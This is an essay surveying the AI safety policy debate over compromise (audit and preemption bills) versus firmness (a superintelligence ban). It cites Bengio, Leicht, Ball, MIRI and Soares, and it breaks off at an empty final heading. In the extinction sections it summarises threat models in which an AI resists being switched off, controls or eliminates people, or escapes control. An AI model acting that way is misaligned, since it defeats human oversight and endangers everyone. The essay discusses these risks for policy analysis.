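# Compromise or Firmness in AI Safety Policy When One Side Fears Extinction

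## The dispute, and what compromise means in it

Safety advocates are people and groups who want policy to put preventing an AI catastrophe first. They broadly agree that American law requires too little of the companies building the most capable AI systems, but they disagree about whether to help pass laws they consider inadequate. Many of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, including building AI, and some expect it to kill everyone. Other people who shape the same laws think that risk is small, or that slowing down is the greater danger. Those who want companies to build AI fast, with few rules, are called accelerationists, a label many of them accept.

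In December 2026, the choice between compromise and firmness involves two bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest AI developers submit to independent audits and report safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. It was unlikely to pass when it was introduced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A safety advocate can back the audits or hold out for the ban. Members of Congress could vote for both, but campaigners have limited money and time, and Congress might think it had dealt with the matter once it passed an audit law.

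### Why people disagree about extinction

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio starts from the premise that nobody knows how to make an AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. He argues that a system with its own goals would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and could plausibly do so by controlling them or getting rid of them. Humans bargain with each other because neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and that balance could disappear against a far more capable machine.

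Bengio argues for precaution under uncertainty, but others go further. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the ban in a personal capacity, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course.

On the other side, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, treats extinction as one of the low-probability catastrophes that a safety agenda should consider without letting any one dominate. She expects that AI safety can develop much as aircraft inspection did, which grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Accelerationists worry more that a slowdown would sacrifice economic growth and medical progress, and that China would continue while the United States stops.

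Kasirzadeh and the accelerationists want different laws. She would require adversarial testing and disclosure for AI in safety-critical uses, and would set up incident reporting modeled on aviation's database of near misses. She argues that societies can agree on concrete rules even if they never agree on the probability of extinction. So someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still support much of an audit bill, which gives the two sides something to bargain over.

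### What a compromise is

A compromise is an agreement in which each side accepts less than it thinks right in order to get something it could not get alone. The political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2013) add in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* that each side makes its sacrifice at least partly because the opponent insists on it, and believes it could have had a better agreement if the other had been more reasonable. Their standard case is the American tax reform of 1986 (Gutmann and Thompson, 2010). To close loopholes for the wealthy, Democrats accepted a cut in the top rate from 50 to 28 percent, while Republicans gave up $30 billion a year in deductions to get lower rates. A Los Angeles Times columnist describes a bill of the same type in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), remarking that the FRONTIER Act might leave neither safety advocates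 nor big technology companies entirely happy.

Consensus requires no such sacrifice. Either the parties set their quarrel aside and enact only what all of them already favor, perhaps for different reasons, or argument changes one party's mind, so that it gives up nothing by dropping its old position. Parts of the audit bill may rest on consensus. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If he is right, the companies concede little by accepting audits, and the compromise lies in the clause on preemption, under which federal law would override state laws on the same matter. The July text would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband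 Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

In a side-trade, each party gets all it wants on a different issue. A senator who cares about audits but not about building permits for data centers could vote for a colleague's permitting bill in return for the colleague's vote on audits. Neither would have changed position on AI safety. Trading audits for preemption is a true compromise because both terms concern the same issue. The advocate gains a federal audit but loses the chance of a stricter state one.

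Capitulation is an agreement in which only one side gives way. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) discusses the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Churchill compared Hitler to a gunman who demands two pounds and then settles for one-sixteenth less. Margalit thinks this misdescribes the British position. Chamberlain never claimed to have been coerced and believed he had made a real compromise; the threat was against Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the deal. Margalit observes that disputes over whether an agreement is a capitulation are hard to settle because people see their own concessions as sacrifices and play down everyone else's. A safety advocate who backs the audit bill can therefore expect to be accused of capitulation. To test that charge, we can ask what the companies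 would give up under the bill that they would otherwise have kept.

Splitting the difference means settling at or near the midpoint between two demands, whatever the merits of either. Margalit illustrates it with the biblical story of Abraham buying a burial plot from Ephron. Suppose the plot is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price between those leaves both better off. The midpoint is 325, but in the Bible Abraham pays 400. Margalit reserves the fuller sense of compromise for settlements not too far from some central value. He allows that the parties can also compromise by redescribing their dispute, for instance from one over who owns a holy site to one over who may use it and when.

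The midpoint is a poor guide for AI law. An audit and a ban cannot be placed on a single scale as two prices can, so nobody can say what is halfway between them. Meeting halfway also rewards exaggeration. If Ephron could convince Abraham that he valued the plot at 400, the midpoint would rise from 325 to 425.

### What happens without a deal

The same sale shows why an offer should be judged against the no-deal outcome, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Without a sale, Abraham keeps his silver and has nowhere to bury his wife. At 400 shekels, he pays 75 more than the midpoint but is still 50 better off than with no sale. If a neighbor had offered him an equally good plot for 300, the same offer from Ephron would have been a bad one.

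In politics, the consequences of not reaching a deal can change over time, so an offer worth taking in July may no longer be worth taking in December. Gutmann and Thompson count the consequences of inaction as part of the status quo. For example, if Congress had refused to compromise on the federal debt ceiling in 2011, the economy would not have stayed as it was. If Congress passes no AI law in 2027, developers will go on building more capable systems, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois will continue to bind them. Congress may also try again on different terms. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) cites Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, who said they could now press for stronger safeguards instead of taking the concessions negotiated in the outgoing Congress.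 Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is already rewriting it with floor preemption, which overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones standing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner.

Two people who equally fear extinction can also disagree about what would happen without a deal. One expects companies to reach superintelligence within a few years under present rules, so almost anything that slows them seems like a gain. The other expects public alarm to produce a much stronger law soon, and so sees a downside to settling early.

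### A ladder of policies

The measures on offer run from promises that no one can enforce to outright prohibition.

| Policy | What it obliges a company to do | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Nothing enforceable; the company keeps its promise for as long as it chooses | White House accord, September 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Write and publish an account of how it manages the most severe risks | Law in California; New York's law requires similar disclosures |
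| Incident reporting | Report serious safety failures when they happen | Law in California and New York |
| Independent audit | Let outsiders check whether it follows its safety rules | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 |
| Government power to halt a model | Stop building, releasing or using a model when an official orders it | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| Conditional pause | Stop advanced development until a regulator exists and has set rules | Proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill |
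| Ban | Never build or deploy superintelligence | Proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill |

How strict a measure is depends on how it is drafted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), an early version of the federal audit proposal would have sent licensed auditors into the largest companies every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. It would also have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The auditors would have checked whether each company kept to a safety plan that the company itself had written.

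The power to halt a model can be narrow too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The strictest proposals carry a different kind of penalty. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

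President Trump stands on the lowest rung. He has encouraged "self-policing", and the accord he and six technology executives signed in September relies largely on voluntary measures, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so they stand around the second, third and fourth rungs, at least on those bills. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, the companies at the leading edge of the technology. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for incident reports and government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

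A new group named Irreplaceable goes further, with a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Sanders and Casar want both the pause and the permanent ban, and several employees of AI companies have endorsed their bill.

Safety advocates differ in how much they think policy must do. Someone who believes that only an enforced halt to building superintelligence would be enough regards anything less as a partial measure. Someone whose main fear is a concealed accident might regard compulsory audits and incident reports as most of what the law should require.

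### Saying, asking and accepting

People use "compromise" for three acts that can occur separately: softening their public statements, asking for less, and accepting less than they asked for. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, did only the last when he co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. He called the situation a "four-alarm fire", described the bill as imperfect and "only the first step", and supported it because it could pass.

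It is normal in politics to accept something very different from what you asked for. Barack Obama campaigned in 2008 for a public health insurance option and against a mandate to buy insurance, but in 2010 he signed a law with the mandate and without the option. Gutmann and Thompson imagine Obama announcing these concessions during the campaign. They argue that no candidate is likely to do this, because he would inspire fewer supporters and would concede before his opponents had conceded anything. People can also change what they say without changing what they ask for, as when a campaigner for a pause stops mentioning extinction and talks about jobs instead.

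People often mistake arguments about one of these acts for arguments about another. Kasirzadeh warns that talk of extinction can sound like science fiction to practical lawmakers. That warning is about speech, and a person could heed it and still vote against every weak bill. Sanders was defending a demand when he said, as quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes and not merely ease off the gas. In June, a safety group complained that the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That complaint did not settle whether the group should accept a better version later.

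### Three positions and four questions

Advocates who seek compromise would support the best partial measure that improves on having no deal, then return for more. They can still speak bluntly about extinction and ask for a ban. Advocates who hold firm would refuse to support any measure that falls short of a stated demand, and would say so publicly. A third group would compromise on some points and refuse to on others. For example, they might bargain over how often auditors visit but reject any bill that stops states from passing stronger laws. They can draw on Margalit's idea of a rotten compromise, an agreement that one should refuse whatever it gains.

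People who hold these positions disagree on four questions. Does half the policy provide half the safety, or does most of the protection come only with the strongest measures? How much weight should people who fear extinction give to the fact that many informed people do not? Do partial agreements lead to stronger ones, or do they go no further and make whatever they leave out seem acceptable? And does taking a firm position move moderates toward it, or does it isolate the people who take it?

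## The case for seeking compromise

People who favor compromise give several arguments for it, each with its own premises. Some depend on what Congress is likely to pass, and would fail if a strong law were about to succeed. Others concern AI companies or the limits of anyone's judgment. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept any of them.

### A law in hand

Peter Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, observed in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that several writers he admired kept opposing the narrow AI safety laws that legislators proposed. Yet these writers agreed that AI might soon cause disasters that kill thousands or millions of people, and that narrow laws against such disasters would be justified. His example was New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and take reasonable precautions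 against mass-casualty disasters. Critics complained that words such as "unreasonable" were vague, that the state attorney general had too few staff, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib answered that every law has vague terms and every regulator is short of money, so anyone who rejects a bill on those grounds would have to reject all bills.

He thinks people should turn down an imperfect law only if they can describe a better one and have reason to believe that legislators will offer it. In June 2025 he saw no such reason. The Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and he thought most AI bills were much worse than RAISE, so whatever came next would probably be worse too. He also thought delay was harmful, because language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years. Passing RAISE also closed off no options, since Congress could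 still override state laws if bad ones multiplied later.

Salib was writing to people who found the bill too clumsy, but his reasoning also applies to people who find a bill too weak. An advocate who rejects an audit law to hold out for a ban is betting that the refusal makes a ban more likely, by enough to outweigh the audits lost in the meantime. If the audit law would have no effect on the chance of a ban, the advocate should support it.

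*contra leicht on ai pauses* (2026), which opposes compromise, rejects this argument's measure of success. It argues that a policy succeeds if it solves the problem, and that becoming law is no achievement in itself. If only an enforced halt would prevent extinction, a law requiring a published safety plan achieves very little, however early it passes. Salib's comparison still holds if the law lowers the risk somewhat and has no other drawbacks, since the alternative is a period with no law at all.

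The second condition matters more than it seems to. RAISE required no concessions from safety advocates, whereas a federal audit law with preemption would require them to give up state laws, including future ones. Salib opposed the ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering. His argument therefore supports the 2025 state laws much better than it supports accepting preemption in exchange for audits.

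His forecast about Congress has mostly held up. Obernolte and Trahan did offer federal audits within a year, but by December 2026 Congress had enacted nothing, while New York had a law, though weaker than the bill he defended. The main obstacle remains after the midterm elections. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation, and sees this as a reason for Congress to write a modest one. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a strict bill would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

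### Dealing before the politics change

Anton Leicht, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, has a different reason for settling early. He believes that safety advocates and accelerationists are both about to lose influence and should make a deal while they still have some. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (October 2025), he proposed that safety advocates accept fairly broad preemption of state AI laws in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on the most advanced systems.

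As AI enters daily life, voters notice its effects on their jobs and children, and politicians respond to those worries. Leicht accepts that safety advocates will gain on accelerationists as this happens, because a public that dislikes AI tends to favor regulation. But he thinks the contest between the two camps will matter less and less to what Congress does. As he put it in *Seductive Salience* the following April, "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Most laws about layoffs or children's chatbots would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

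Safety advocates usually answer that they have allies. In 2025 they joined child-safety groups and labor unions to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks this alliance held because the ban threatened a law that each member wanted. He expects the alliance to do much worse at passing a law. A union worried about layoffs has no reason to back a bill on catastrophic risk when it could have a bill that deals only with layoffs. Safety advocates might persuade the union to add a clause on catastrophic risk to its own bill. But if a wavering legislator demanded the clause's removal shortly before the vote, the union would have to endanger its bill to keep the clause, and Leicht doubts that it would.

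Money makes this worse. Leading the Future is a super-PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched it with $100 million. Leicht imagines its staff calling congressional offices, mentioning the money, and naming safety groups the offices should stop meeting. The super-PAC might never need to spend much of the money. Few voters choose a candidate based on frontier AI safety, so a member of Congress who complies loses little.

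The same call would fail against child-safety groups, because voters care about children. Leicht concludes that the super-PAC probably could not block a popular child-safety bill but could get a clause on catastrophic risk removed from it. The child-safety groups might then decide that AI safety advocates attract well-funded opponents, and stop inviting them to meetings. Donors who support AI safety can spend money too, but they cannot protect every member of Congress, and some members would rather keep AI money out of their elections, whichever side would win.

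A deal would give Leading the Future less reason to attack, and Leicht thinks accelerationists need one too. In a follow-up a week later, he wrote that the technology investors and officials around Trump bring him money and expertise but very few votes. Such a group does best on issues that voters ignore, and voters are starting to pay attention to AI. Its campaign money will also have less effect once voters have their own opinions. He warned safety advocates against hoping for the group's downfall, because he expected populists who understand the technology less well to replace it.

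Leicht proposes that the bargaining start in private. Groups that depend on their allies could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. This would protect their alliances as long as the private assurances stayed secret.

His opponents gained a counterargument in December 2025, when Republican leaders gave up on putting preemption into the annual defense bill. It was the second time preemption had failed that year. Child-safety groups, safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had all opposed it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* treated this as proof that preemption could not pass without a serious federal standard. If this alliance keeps winning, its members can wait for a better deal.

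Some experimental evidence also counts against the idea that politicians will find AI an irresistible issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action, and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. These results weaken both Leicht's forecast of a populist wave and the hope that a mass movement will win a ban.

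Leicht had anticipated the point about the alliance. He never doubted that it could block proposals, but he argues that loyalty to it does not by itself produce any law. If preemption is defeated, there are still no federal safety rules. He can also cite the NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues report, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice of candidates, though the poll does not show whether they were thinking of extinction or their electricity bills.

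Leicht's predictions about timing have been less consistent. In October 2025 he advised against waiting for the midterms because he expected the opportunities for frontier safety law to be smaller afterward. By January 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he expected the best opportunity to come just after the midterms and to close once the presidential primaries began in late 2027. He also thought Trump would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance as a candidate. That is a more hopeful view than Londono's. Advocates' bargaining power may well fade with time, even if Leicht first got the date wrong. But advocates who rushed to meet the first date would have been bargaining with a Republican Congress, and might have settled for less than a Democratic one would give.

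### What the other side offers

Leicht was responding to an offer from Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and is one of the writers Salib had criticized for opposing safety bills. About a week before Leicht's essay, Ball published draft legislation in *Be It Enacted*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Developers with large research budgets would have to disclose how they test for the most severe risks and what they do to reduce them. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend the model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children. In return, for three years, states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. General laws on negligence, consumer protection and civil rights would still apply to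 AI.

Ball wants a deal because he fears that the number and variety of state laws will distract developers and hold back a vital technology. He also thinks the evidence that advanced systems can help people mount cyberattacks or misuse biology is strong enough to justify modest action now. He expects detailed government instructions for reducing those risks to do more harm than good, so he would let companies choose their methods and require them to explain their choices publicly. Most leading developers already write such safety documents, so he tells the industry that disclosure is about as small a concession as it could hope to make in exchange for three years of preemption. He admits that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that they do not agree on the right rules for AI.

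The offer requires little of companies, so it also gives safety advocates little. California had just enacted a disclosure law much like the first part of Ball's proposal, so advocates already had most of what he was offering. Leicht supported the general idea but thought advocates would need at least some light testing of models before release, or basic rules for the companies as a whole. In exchange, he wanted them to stop adding provisions about other harms to safety bills.

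Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, would ask for even more in exchange for preemption than Ball, who thinks disclosure is a fair trade. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) assessed the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act and already contained independent audits. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law as written, and he urged Congress to fix it. Someone who wants a compromise can thus still reject a particular bill, even one with audits, if it requires states to give up too much.

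The industry's allies have reason to offer more. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, concedes that preemption will need votes from both parties even with the White House pushing for it. Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to compromise. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes talking to people at The Curve, a fall 2025 conference in Berkeley that brought the two camps together. He reports that few of them would have refused to enact such a deal if they could, but many suspected the other side of wanting to cheat.

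### Small changes inside companies

Safety advocates can also bargain with AI companies directly. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, works mostly on cheap ways for companies to reduce risk, and on getting them to spend slightly more. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he calls people who work this way moderates, and people who campaign for costly restrictions radicals. He thinks that if a change is small and cheap, talking to the company usually works better than persuading an uninformed public to demand it.

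Shlegeris's main argument is that seeking minor changes at AI companies encourages careful thinking. Employees of these companies know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs and think less of him for it. When an argument fails to persuade them, he can look for a better one. He does not have to sound more certain than he is, and he expects them to change his mind from time to time. He also asks for specific things and can see whether he gets them. A campaigner has fewer chances to check, and may be fooled for longer by a politician who only pretends to agree. Shlegeris thinks many radicals spend their days working out what will catch the attention of people who know little about AI, and that this has made their thinking sloppy. He adds that people who seek minor changes in government have many of the same advantages, because officials understand their own institutions and raise informed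 objections.

He writes that these benefits are not strong reasons to believe moderates have the right overall strategy. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine joining one. He works from outside the companies and thinks that working inside one would pose substantial risks to a person's judgment. The post gives no count of the measures companies have adopted, so it is better evidence that the work is instructive than that it succeeds.

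Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, replied that wanting to seem moderate is a source of error. He cited two reports from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One put the median date for human-level AI at around 2050, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent. He thinks people in that circle settled on such estimates because those numbers sounded reasonable to the group.

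Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, while Shlegeris was defending moderate methods. Someone can expect the worst and still work on persuading engineers to take easy precautions. Shlegeris's own beliefs are hardly moderate, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". Others pointed out that a few mistaken moderates prove no more than a few mistaken radicals would. They also said that Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of the reports, and he agreed.

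This reply addresses the examples better than the underlying worry. Shlegeris agrees that people who work with AI companies often become too friendly toward them. An expert audience is good at catching factual errors but less likely to catch an assumption that all its members share, and most people who build AI for a living assume that somebody should be building it.

### Keeping the developers' goodwill

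In a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander asks readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. AI safety advocates and AI companies mixed in this way at the time, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading developers. Alexander's readers often asked him why people who feared these companies' products did not treat the companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

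Alexander answered by listing what safety advocates could lose by fighting the AI companies. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. They were listening to proposals for a shared policy on publishing dangerous results, and they might help to draft regulation. Most AI researchers outside the safety field felt neutral or friendly toward it, but if safety advocates campaigned against AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Shaming would also work best on the companies that cared most about safety, and if those slowed down, less careful ones would take the lead. Alexander illustrated this with dates he admitted were made up. OpenAI might reach superintelligence in 2040 and at least try whatever safety methods existed by then, while Facebook might reach it in 2044 and not try them.

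Alexander found the case for turning on the AI companies "pretty slim", because doing so would hurt the nearest ones most and the distant ones hardly at all. But he also provided much of the case against his own view. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about AI safety, and he thought the creation of OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind, which would mean that friendly relations had helped to produce the danger. He also noted that hostile regulation had stopped industries before, citing Europe's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power. He did not object to regulation as such, and was willing to consider an alliance with unions and privacy advocates to slow AI down, or even rules written to suit the three largest companies, provided that the rules made them go slowly.

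Some of Alexander's premises hold up less well now. Employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban, so a demand to stop does not turn every researcher against the people who make it. Nor does being polite to AI companies guarantee peace with them, since one of OpenAI's leaders helped launch the super-PAC that Leicht expects to target safety groups. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, the kind of help Alexander was afraid of losing. The risk an advocate takes by confronting an AI company now depends a good deal on which company it is.

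### Steps that can be revised

The last argument for compromise is that anyone in this dispute could be mistaken. If someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent is wrong, a permanent ban would give up cures and economic growth for nothing. Someone who puts it at 1 percent may also be wrong, and would want auditors in place to discover the mistake. Both could accept a law that gathers information and that Congress can change when people know more.

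Ball reasons this way, writing that many questions about AI remain open and don't all need to be settled now. Under his proposal, the limits on state laws would lapse after three years, while the disclosure rules would stay. The June 2026 draft was less favorable to safety advocates on this point because, according to Broadband Breakfast, its audits would have lapsed along with its main limits on the states. LawAI calls the general idea "radical optionality", meaning research and policy that preserve flexibility.

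The problem with compromise is that extinction cannot be undone. In *contra leicht on ai pauses*, the critic observes that a main purpose of transparency and audits is to find out whether a system is too dangerous, and asks what should happen if it is. Advocates of modest steps seldom answer, and the critic calls their position of "maybe pause later" incoherent. In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* (2026), the writer says he used to recommend that governments build a "pause button", the ability to halt AI development if necessary. He now thinks that idea wholly inadequate, and suspects he liked it mainly because nobody could object to it.

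Leicht replied to the critic that a pause is harder to undo than it looks. He doubts that the investment now paying for AI would survive one. Companies and governments would still want the technology and look for other ways to build it, some of them hidden from regulators. When the pause ended, development might resume in places and forms that are harder to govern. He also expects any pause Congress could pass would bind only the United States. The critic expects national security officials to strongly oppose a one-country pause, and expects the president to either veto it or seek an international one instead. The critic also thinks the extra time would be valuable because people could use it to make AI safer.

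Both sides claim that their policy keeps more options open, and which of them is right depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Congress can repeal a ban or strengthen an audit law, but no one can count on recalling a superintelligence that has escaped control. Taking three years to learn from a trial of audits is sensible if such systems are ten years away, but reckless if they are two years away. Someone who favors revisable steps but fears the shorter timeline should want the first version of the law to let officials halt a model based on what auditors find.

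## The case for holding firm

Most people who argue for firmness expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon. They also think advocates of compromise misjudge politicians, which someone could believe even if they thought extinction was unlikely.

### Rules that leave the outcome unchanged

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. MIRI expects AI to keep improving after it reaches human level. In the board game Go, programs went in a single year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Like Bengio, MIRI thinks nobody knows how to control an AI that capable, so a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. It expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods.

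If that is correct, a rule that makes companies build superintelligence in a more orderly way saves nobody. A published safety plan would only describe how a company intends to build a system that kills everyone. Incident reports help people learn from small accidents, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, applied the same reasoning when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI in September 2026. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

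In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI's governance team rated four possible futures for four dangers: people losing control of AI, people misusing it, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
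| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher find only a halt to advanced AI development acceptable, and call the other three options "reckless and dangerous". A halt could last decades and give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war and control the AI it built, all while moving quickly. Mutual sabotage works only while each country can monitor and disrupt the other's projects. Under light-touch regulation, they expect companies to race each other, foreign governments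 to steal their models, and terrorists to get help with biological weapons from models that anyone can download.

The two writers based the ratings on their own judgment, without calculation, and they speak for their team rather than for MIRI as a whole. They admit that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI, and would leave open how development would resume.

An audit law on its own would leave the United States in the Light-Touch scenario. But Barnett and Scher do not dismiss light rules entirely, since their list of about 400 research questions includes what governments should be able to see inside private AI projects and how to get from light rules to an off switch. Their argument therefore counts mainly against rules that neither reduce the danger nor bring a halt closer. It also assumes that building AI more carefully would hardly change the odds of extinction.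 Someone who thinks good engineering could cut those odds from 50 percent to 40 has a strong reason to want engineering rules.

### Telling officials what one believes

In 2023, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and a co-writer named Gabe argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They were responding to reasoning they kept hearing from people who feared AI. These people said it would be wonderful if companies stopped trying to build human-level AI, but that companies wouldn't, and that anyone who demanded a stop would lose credibility on more modest proposals. They concluded that it was better to ask for the modest proposals and keep quiet about the rest, without telling outright lies.

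Leahy and Gabe also had a practical complaint. Many safety advocates were then praising responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Leahy and Gabe say that many of these advocates privately thought developing such models should stop altogether. Outsiders noticed only the praise and told the pair that most safety advocates disagreed with them.

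A commenter on the essay argued that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent which they prefer. Another commenter asked whether the people who stayed silent believed in the danger at all, since Leahy and Gabe might be mistaking disagreement for deceit. These replies narrow the charge of dishonesty to people who think development should stop but let officials believe they don't.

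A third commenter cited a Senate hearing in May 2023. Sen. Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The senators could not have learned from that answer whether he still had extinction in mind.

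Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks officials would respond better to candor about AI danger than most advocates expect. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

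His other evidence comes from early readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The two men asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that one official, Rep. Brad Sherman, later went further and held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

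This is good evidence that serious people will listen to talk of extinction, but weaker evidence of what they would vote for. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI center. He doubted that the present course leads to extinction and recommended prudent steps against the worst case. An audit law fits that recommendation at least as well as a ban does.

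Advocates who warn of a more familiar danger instead of extinction may also get the wrong law. Soares points out in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that a rule against deepfakes does little to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He suspects there is too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

In the comments on *A case for courage*, Shlegeris, who defended moderate methods, agreed that advocates should not sound ashamed of their beliefs. But he warned them against treating contested claims as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares accepted this and added that by courage he meant naming the real problem, which a person can do politely.

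### Finding out what is possible

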